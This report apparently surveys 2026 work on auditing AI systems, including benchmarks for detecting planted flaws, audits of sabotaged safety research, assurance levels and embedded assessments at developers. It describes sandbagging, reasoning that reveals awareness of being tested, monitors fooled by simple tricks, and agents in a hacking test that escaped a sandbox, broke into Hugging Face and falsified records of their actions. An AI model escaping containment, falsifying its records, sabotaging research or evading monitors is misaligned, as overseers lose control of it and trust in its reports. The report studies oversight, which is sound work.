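| Completing a started answer, with prompts by a second AI model | Black-box | 51.6% |
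| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools depended on a second model to write many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. It never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools made results worse. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads.

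Tools with similar average detection rates can also find different flaws. With Petri's summaries, the investigator detected a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it had only chat. But it detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with the summaries and in 60 with chat alone. An assessor who knows which flaw matters to the client should choose the tool that detects that kind of flaw most often.

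Black-box tools gave the best results, but assessors may still need deeper access. In the four-team game, Anthropic found that tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to its agent's success. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer white-box method, an add-on trained to make a model describe behaviours it has learned. On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on, compared with 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. The 59% rate is only one point ahead of the best black-box tool in the table, a difference that means very little because the benchmark has only 14 different behaviours.

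AuditBench contains only flawed models, and the investigator has to make ten guesses every time, so its success rates measure only sensitivity. They also overstate the sensitivity of a real audit, because a real auditor would have to decide which of the ten guesses to believe.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 small statistical models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted a flaw in 24 of them, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, or 96%. But it also reported many other problems, about 11 checkable ones per audit, and 60% of the checkable reports failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that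 were too small to count, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. A hospital that received such a list would need somebody to check every item. These prediction models are far simpler than a chatbot, so the 96% does not carry over to audits of general-purpose systems.

Developers already use automated audits to describe their real models. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, put Gemini models through 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to sabotage the work, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from overeagerness to reach a goal or play a role. The low rate is reassuring only if a model with a real tendency to sabotage would misbehave more often in the same jobs. Researchers could check this by running the jobs on models like Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs.

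### Whether assessors agree

A detection rate is an average over assessors, but a buyer usually hires only one. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had several people audit the same material. The study concerns how to check safety research done by AI systems, a growing problem for AI developers. A human expert stood in for the AI and completed ten research projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached wrong conclusions. Twenty-five auditors made 104 audits of these 22 records. They had 90 minutes per audit and could use AI tools and run experiments.

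The auditors gave each record a probability of sabotage. If a probability of 54% or higher counts as an alarm, they caught 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. A clean result would lower the 10% starting chance of sabotage used above only to about 7%, and an alarm would raise it only to about 15%. If 1% of projects were sabotaged, which may be closer to reality, Shenoy and colleagues calculate that fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

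Auditors of the same record often found different problems. The 12 sabotaged records contained 33 separate acts of sabotage, and only two of these were at least partly identified by every auditor who had the chance to find them. Auditors also missed some of the same acts. On one record, four of five auditors fully identified one serious act of sabotage and the fifth partly identified it, but all five missed two others that were just as serious.

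Hiring a second auditor would help somewhat. A single audit earned 21.9% of the available marks for identifying sabotage, with half marks for a partial answer. Taking the better answer from two audits raised this to 33.9%, compared with about 39% if auditors missed things independently. Both two-audit figures assume that someone can tell which answer is better.

An AI model may give a human auditor a better second opinion than another person would. Claude Fable 5.1, working alone and without running experiments, fully identified 31.8% of the acts of sabotage, compared with 17.4% for the average human audit. The study is too small to establish that the model is better than human auditors. But GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two acts that no human had found, even partly, so a team of humans and models would have caught more than the humans alone.

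Assessors' results can differ because of the testing set-up as well as judgement. METR and AISI both found that the same model scores differently under different settings. If two assessors reported their scores without the settings, a buyer might think they disagreed about the model.

### Proficiency testing

Laboratories in other fields check their agreement through proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same reference item, such as a blood sample with a known amount of cholesterol, to many laboratories. Each one measures it in its usual way, and the organiser calculates

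z = (x − X)/σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A z-score between −2 and 2 is normally satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction requires the laboratory to find out what went wrong.

For AI, the reference item could be a fixed version of a model together with a hacking test. Suppose careful repeated testing has put the model's success rate at 40%, with an acceptable spread of 5 points. An assessor who reports 52% gets a z-score of 2.4, which is high enough to justify checking the assessor's settings. The check might show that the assessor gave the model more computing power or a different number of attempts.

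In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government AI institutes ran a joint pilot test on Meta's Llama 3.1, and their international network has held further joint exercises since. Joint tests of an ordinary model can show that assessors disagree, but not which of them is right, because nobody knows the true answer. If the model had deliberately planted flaws, each assessor's findings could be checked against them.

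For audits that end in an alarm or a clean result, the organiser would send each assessor a mixed batch of flawed and sound models. The batch would have to be large, because an assessor would have to catch 11 flaws out of 11 to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 75%, and pass 59 sound models out of 59 to show that its specificity is above 95%. Taylor and colleagues' main game had only three sound models, and Treutlein and colleagues' had two. The organiser would also need new models for every round, since auditors who know the answers can't retake the test.

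### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

All these detection rates come from flaws that researchers planted. Natural flaws arise by accident from the data and rewards used in a model's training, and they may be easier or harder to find. An assessor who found 75% of planted flaws might find a much smaller share of the natural ones.

The way researchers plant a flaw affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their 56 models in four different ways. Averaged across tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, although all four groups had the same 14 behaviours. Another possible explanation is that some models might simply show their flaw more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference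 for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. When they tried to detect the quirks from the models' internal activity, one tool identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in these models, but only 16.3% in a second set that acquired the same quirks by a different route.

The most realistic test models were often among the hardest to audit. The researchers built the quirk into these models' original training instead of adding it afterwards, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. This suggests that trials with quickly made test models overstate how well auditing tools would work on real ones. The models in the study were tiny by current standards and the quirks trivial, so the size of the effect may differ in a large commercial system.

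Planting can also make a flaw unrealistically hard to find. AISI's team trained its models specifically to defeat auditors, which fits a dishonest developer better than an honest one whose model went wrong by accident. Damage to the model can have the same effect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined two published sets of test models, including Szablewski and colleagues', and found that planting the flaw had often harmed the model in other ways. Some models could no longer hold a normal conversation. In 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, a tool that translates internal activity into words worked better the more general knowledge the model had kept (a correlation of 0.76). A method that fails on a damaged model might therefore succeed on a healthy one. Wang and colleagues propose checking every test model before use to confirm that it shows the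 flaw, keeps its other abilities and still produces natural-looking output.

Even the first of these checks can fail. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, wanted to use a version of AuditBench built on a smaller model. Only 7 of 13 models met the criteria they had set in advance for clearly showing the planted behaviour. When an auditor finds nothing in a model that barely has the planted behaviour, the trial understates the method's sensitivity.

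Kane and colleagues also tried their method on flaws that nobody had planted, which is the most direct reply to the objection. The method trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has it. They tested it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Other researchers had found this fault only through a large search for prompts that trigger it. When 5% of the adjustable weights were trained, false claims reached 64% of their level under full training. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the earlier search had not found in the model, the figure was zero. The auditor has to suspect the right behaviour in advance, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

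Trials on natural flaws are also biased, because researchers can use only flaws that somebody has already found, and those are probably easier to find than the rest. No single trial can therefore establish a method's true sensitivity. An assessor can instead test the method on flaws planted in several ways and on known natural ones, then report the range of sensitivities. If the two AuditBench averages were the ends of that range and the specificity were 95%, a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to between 5% and 8%.

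## Inspection inside the developer: access levels and embedded assessments

Auditors can find flaws only in the systems that a developer lets them examine. Most outside evaluators test a model over the internet, shortly before its release. They can't see which other models the company runs, what its staff use them for, or whether anyone would notice if one of them misbehaved. In 2026, assessors began to examine these things from inside the companies.

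### What each kind of access allows

With black-box access, an assessor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, as a customer does. A customer's account normally has the safeguards switched on, so failing a task is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. The assessor also can't be sure that the model under test is the one the developer will release. A developer can partly solve these problems by letting the assessor switch off the filters and test several versions of the model.

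Grey-box access lets the assessor see some of what happens between input and output, such as the probabilities of words the model did not choose. They might also train the model further, which is how AISI's auditors restored the full performance of models that had been sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues also suggest comparing a statistical signature of the model with the public product to check that the two are the same. Reading a model's written reasoning can help too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR experiment in which monitoring programs caught 80% of misbehaviour on average when they could read the reasoning, and 52% when they could not.

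White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity, which an assessor needs to detect or suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested when the model doesn't say so. This access gives assessors more methods to try, but it doesn't yet guarantee that they will find more, since the best white-box tool on AuditBench did only about as well as the best black-box one.

Researchers draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Brundage and colleagues include word probabilities in the access needed for their lowest level of audit, while Charnock and colleagues count them among a model's internals. An assessor should therefore list exactly what access the developer provided.

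### Documents and interviews

To judge how a company manages risk, an assessor needs its incident logs, the minutes of its release decisions and its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Access to a model's weights can't replace these documents, because the weights don't record information such as who approved the release. Records of computing power also matter, because if a company's known projects account for only 70% of the computing power it used, the rest may have gone into a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

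Interviews reveal practices that nobody wrote down. For example, a company's policy may require the safety team to approve every release, and the files may contain an approval for each one, but an engineer might explain that the team usually signs after the launch. Documents also help assessors check the interviews, since employees may hold back in front of an outsider or move sensitive discussions to a channel the outsider can't read.

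### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its reasoning; a few documents and key staff | Private capability tests, some deliberate attacks on the system, document review | Already possible |
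| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing power and decisions; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, searching for sandbagging, comparing practice with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or employee | Continuous automated monitoring, study of models' internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
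| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure; physical facilities at short notice | Hardware checks, several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

All the future dates assumed new investment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year, but they describe these figures as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

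The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence and can discover that the company selected its most flattering test results, but could still miss a hidden training run. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a determined and well-funded attempt to cheat, and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

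If a developer claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot break into a well-defended network, an AAL-1 auditor could report that it found no evidence against the claim in three weeks of testing. An AAL-2 auditor could also report that the developer's own tests took place as described. If the developer claimed that none of its models could break in, only an auditor at AAL-3 or above could give much assurance, because the claim would also cover models the auditor had never heard of.

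The levels describe what auditors see and do, not how often they catch problems. An AAL-2 audit is more thorough than an AAL-1 audit, but researchers would have to try both on companies or models with known flaws to learn how much more AAL-2 detects.

### How an audit can be right about a part and wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues list four ways auditors commit an abstraction error, the mistake of treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole.

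They call the first portfolio blindness, in which the auditor examines the best-known or best-behaved model and overlooks the others. Some of the others may be adapted for individual customers and run in those customers' own data centres. If a company has 40 systems and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. An audit that clears only the flagship model barely lowers that chance.

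Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. For example, a developer might start sending some customers' requests to a different model. The auditor's report would then be accurate only for the earlier system.

A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses to plan an attack in one conversation may help with harmless-looking pieces of it in several others, and a program could then combine the pieces into the full plan. Conversely, good controls can make a model with dangerous skills fairly safe to offer. Auditors therefore have to test the assembled system as well as its components.

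The fourth error concerns security. A company may protect its public product well but leave its model weights or research files exposed. If thieves copied the weights, the safeguards the auditor tested would no longer matter. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

### When a conclusion expires

Even a conclusion about the whole company becomes outdated. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and define which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would be suspended or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed the change.

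How often auditors check something should depend on how quickly it changes. They might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated tools to monitor the public product's behaviour continuously. But the field has not agreed on what counts as a material change. Developers adjust their systems so often that a strict definition would lead to certificates being suspended constantly, while a loose one would let a series of small changes add up unnoticed.

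A simple model shows how quickly a conclusion can lose its value. If material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r a month, the chance that none has occurred after t months is

P(still valid) = e^(−rt)

If a company makes one material change every two months on average, a three-month-old report has a 22% chance of still describing it correctly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March. Readers can therefore see that the findings were two months old when METR published them in May.

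### Three weeks at Anthropic

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually in the developer's offices. The first one at a leading AI company took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor the AI agents that work inside the company.

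The evaluator found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. Some of the agents' activity never reached the monitors, and simple tricks could reliably fool them. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR described one of the flaws as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours of hearing about it.

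These findings affect how far readers can rely on the company's own figures. Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch more than 80% of harmful behaviour, but that figure applies only to activity the monitors cover. Suppose they cover 90% of harmful actions and flag 80% of those, and staff review 90% of the flags in time to intervene. The company would then stop about 65% of harmful actions, and fewer if the agents were trying to deceive the monitors.

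One outsider found all this in three weeks, which suggests that Anthropic's own checks had missed a good deal and that a longer search would have found more. METR's published account does not mention testing whether people act on the monitors' warnings, which is the last step. The exercise was done once, with only a tentative plan for another, and METR describes no formal procedure for escalating a serious concern if Anthropic had declined to fix it. It covered only one subject and, in Brundage and colleagues' terms, combined unusually deep access with the duration of an AAL-1 audit.

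### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of internal models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. OpenAI had previously reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of the activity of its internal coding agents. But as Charnock and colleagues explain, the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these hacking tests. Readers therefore could not use the reported figure to judge how well OpenAI monitored the tests. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also reached outside companies' systems during tests.

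METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six, because they had to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and request a fuller set of records. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents used. They concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

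The records were unreliable. The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they reviewed showed signs of techniques that the agents used to falsify the record of their actions. The investigators could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, so they based their explanation of the agents' motives on what the agents wrote at the time and did not test it by experiment.

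The volume of material was also a problem. At ten seconds per entry, one person would need more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two working years, to read the message board. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 and were often unreliable. Sampling helps only with common behaviour. If an assessor read 3,000 random entries and found no sign of a particular kind of sabotage, up to 1,200 entries on the board could still contain it.

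A developer could exploit this, or innocently cause the same problem, by handing over an enormous archive and making hardly anyone available to explain it. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators a right to interview staff, watch demonstrations and ask for more material. They also want a developer that refuses a request to give its reasons. An engineer who knows where the logs have gaps can save an evaluator weeks, but only if the evaluator knows what to ask. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

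### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues drew on these two cases, and on inspections in other industries, to list seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before they begin.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Any internal system or practice | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment |
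| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | On request, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with special investigations after serious incidents and major changes |
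| What are the terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | No set person, a senior employee, the board or a government | A named senior employee, then the board |

To assess alignment, evaluators would test versions of a model saved during its training as well as the finished product. A habit can appear partway through training and then become invisible if the model stops writing about it. During one part of OpenAI's training of o3, for example, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues also describe a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to pursue rewards. The company's automated alignment tests detected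 no severe problem in it, although it readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

The evidence for the other recommendations varies. METR's exercise at Anthropic showed that outsiders can usefully test monitoring. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded trial that has tested the limits on agents. Such a test would require access to some of a company's most sensitive security settings.

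Their case for a continuous presence depends on how fast developers change their systems. Quarterly visits would leave long gaps. A developer that chooses the dates can prepare for them, and may commission reviews mainly when it expects good results. Unannounced visits would avoid this, but they are hard to arrange when inspectors first need security checks and company laptops. Inspectors already in the building can look at a system on an ordinary day without waiting for either.

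Charnock and colleagues suggest eventually adding a government body to the last row, for serious concerns that a board has failed to address. They expect this to be difficult while assessments are voluntary, because a company might refuse to admit inspectors who could report it to the government.

### The AEF-1 standard

Some of these terms already appear in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and bars payment that depends on the result. Evaluators should choose their own methods and decide what counts as success or failure, instead of confirming the tests the company selected. The forum also recommends standard contract terms, so that a developer can't pick the evaluator who asks for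 the least access.

AEF-1 predates the first embedded assessment. The forum has since endorsed embedding and published minimum conditions for it. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should keep full editorial control of their reports and avoid significant commercial ties to the company. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. An evaluator can therefore follow AEF-1 on independence and still have to negotiate access with each developer.

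### Trade secrets and legal risk

Developers have reason to keep inspectors out, because people who work in an office overhear conversations and see projects unrelated to their assignment. They also learn things that no contract lists, such as how engineers improve an agent.

Working on site reduces the risk of a break-in through stolen credentials, which are among the most common ways into a company's systems. A remote evaluator with deep access needs credentials that work over the internet. On site, the developer can provide its own laptops, record what evaluators open and check their notes before they leave. Software that would protect both sides' secrets during a remote audit has so far worked only on small systems.

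Charnock and colleagues also recommend a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must similarly wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately. This is a good answer for individuals but less convincing for organisations, since METR has now worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such an organisation would have to keep a separate team for each client, which is hard with so few qualified people.

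Inspectors may also find something that embarrasses the company or exposes it to a lawsuit. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear the risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything unwelcome would provide no assurance.

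One possible compromise is an exit clause that lets a developer block the findings as long as the public learns that a review took place. This might persuade reluctant companies to try an assessment. But readers who knew about the clause would have good reason to treat silence after a review as a sign of problems, and anyone relying on the review would still not know what the problems were.

### A continuing arrangement

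Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in September 2026 that his company would admit embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did. Charnock and colleagues report that he promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

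In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture itself, although it says pooled or government funding would be better.

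A permanent team may gradually adopt the developer's point of view, because its members socialize with the people whose work they judge and depend on their cooperation. Other industries accept this risk. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and bank supervisors have a permanent presence at the largest banks. The usual protection is to rotate inspectors, but each new inspector has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and familiarity with those systems is the main advantage of a permanent team.

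Charnock and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, in which the embedded team's colleagues outside the developer regularly review its findings. For this to work, the reviewers would need to see the confidential evidence too. If they saw only the team's summary, they could check its reasoning but not whether the team had stopped noticing problems.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic soon after the arrangement began. On 5 November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had read the confidential version of a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Three weeks is too short to show that the team will stay independent,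 but the review is evidence that it was independent at the start.

The review also shows the value of reading confidential documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it but could plausibly exceed two. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close to two Anthropic thought the factor was.

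### What the company may black out

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised its main finding as Anthropic developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster.

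Amodei had proposed that a developer could redact material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to others or dangerous for security, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar limits. Anthropic's explanation of its redactions fits within these limits, but the redactions still removed most of the key evidence, because almost all the evidence that matters about how quickly a company is improving its models is commercially sensitive.

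METR had some protection because it could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The earlier *Frontier Risk Report* gave readers more information, since METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the terms of the November study let Anthropic remove any non-public information, a much wider power than Amodei had proposed. OpenAI had a similar right in the Hugging Face investigation, but it could not redact an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

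An assessment can still serve its purpose when some of its evidence is hidden, but the hidden evidence in the November study was hard to interpret. METR found several plausible ways to read much of it, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders cannot tell how different it might have been.

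The remedy is to let someone else see the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. At AAL-3, an independent oversight body would also receive them and could inspect the audit itself. Charnock and colleagues suggest sending a largely unredacted report to a government body in the most serious cases. A second evaluator with the same access could also write an independent opinion based on the same evidence. If the two evaluators agreed, readers would have more reason to trust the conclusion, even if most of the report they saw was still redacted.

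## Records of deployed systems and of how developers respond to findings

Tests, trials and inspections cover only what assessors choose to look at. Once a model is on sale, customers give it tasks that no evaluator thought of, connect it to old software, and keep or throw away what it produces. Records of this use can reveal faults that take months to appear. For example, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found that code written by AI agents in open-source projects is reworked more over time than code written by people, which a test on the day the code is written cannot detect.

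Nobody can collect records of a deployed system until people have used it, and by then the developer may have replaced it. The records also leave out whatever nobody noticed, and most of them belong to the developer. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed the logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and found that the share of individual users who gave it at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen almost tenfold since the start of 2026. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, which paid the other two as contractors, and nobody can repeat the analysis without the company's logs. The figure is based on what users asked for, whether or not Codex managed to do it.

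Surveys can cover people who don't use a product and so don't appear in its logs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers and found that in most occupations, fewer than half use generative AI. It also found that studies of chat logs tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. A developer that relied on its logs could therefore misjudge which professions depend on its model.

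### How often OpenAI's research agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures capability through the work of the company's own researchers, who hand many of their tasks to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

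An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company produced similar figures for January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, a fifth of all tasks had no clear outcome, a success rate of 46% among the rest could mean anything from 37% to 57% overall. The earlier figures also counted tasks in which a person had intervened, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Readers therefore have to check whether "success" means unaided success.

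Researchers also decide what to delegate. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices by the researchers could explain part of the improvement. The effect could be large, because success varies widely between types of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference coding (writing the software that runs finished models). At these rates, if researchers delegated only these two types of work, raising the share of training-run checks from 10% to 40% of tasks would raise the overall success rate from about 30% to about 47%, even if the agents had not improved at either.

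OpenAI could separate the two explanations by giving October's agents a random sample of March's tasks. It would have to restore the files to their March state, since an agent might otherwise find a finished solution in them. Until someone runs this test, the figures are evidence that OpenAI's agents complete a growing share of the work researchers choose to give them, but not that the agents could do 46% of all research tasks of that length.

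Readers also cannot use the figures to rank companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, with tasks weighted by the human working time they represent. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude. OpenAI reports the share of delegated tasks that succeed.

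Measures of activity are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. Both numbers would rise if agents repeatedly failed and restarted.

### Programmers write far more code but release little more software

Larger studies of programmers cover what happens after an agent finishes a task. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and compared their later activity. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the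 programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Compared with matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Use of the finished software rose even less. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four.

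Their explanation is that code is of little use until people have reviewed it, combined it with other work and decided to release it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, X is the amount of code, H is human effort, and all three equal 1 before AI. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises finished output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

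The developers chose whether to adopt AI, so those who did might have become more active without it. Demirer and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including by running the same analysis on programming tools without AI. Their data cover little of the software that companies write for their own use, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The study is strong evidence against treating an increase in code as an equal increase in useful software, but it cannot show whether the software got better or worse.

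*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's internal records, which are missing from public data. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed. The study followed 802 developers over 28 months and compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, with colleagues whose use did not change as a control. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept growing with experience. The company came close to its target in the tenth month.

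With the strictest controls, the study estimates that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, so a developer that advertised the full doubling as the effect of its tool would go beyond the evidence. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for the tools. The best models can also improve a lot in ten months. If the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's tests suggest, it grows about sevenfold in that time.

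With more code to review, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, but this is reassuring only if engineers were still finding faults as reliably as before, since faults they missed would not lead to reversals.

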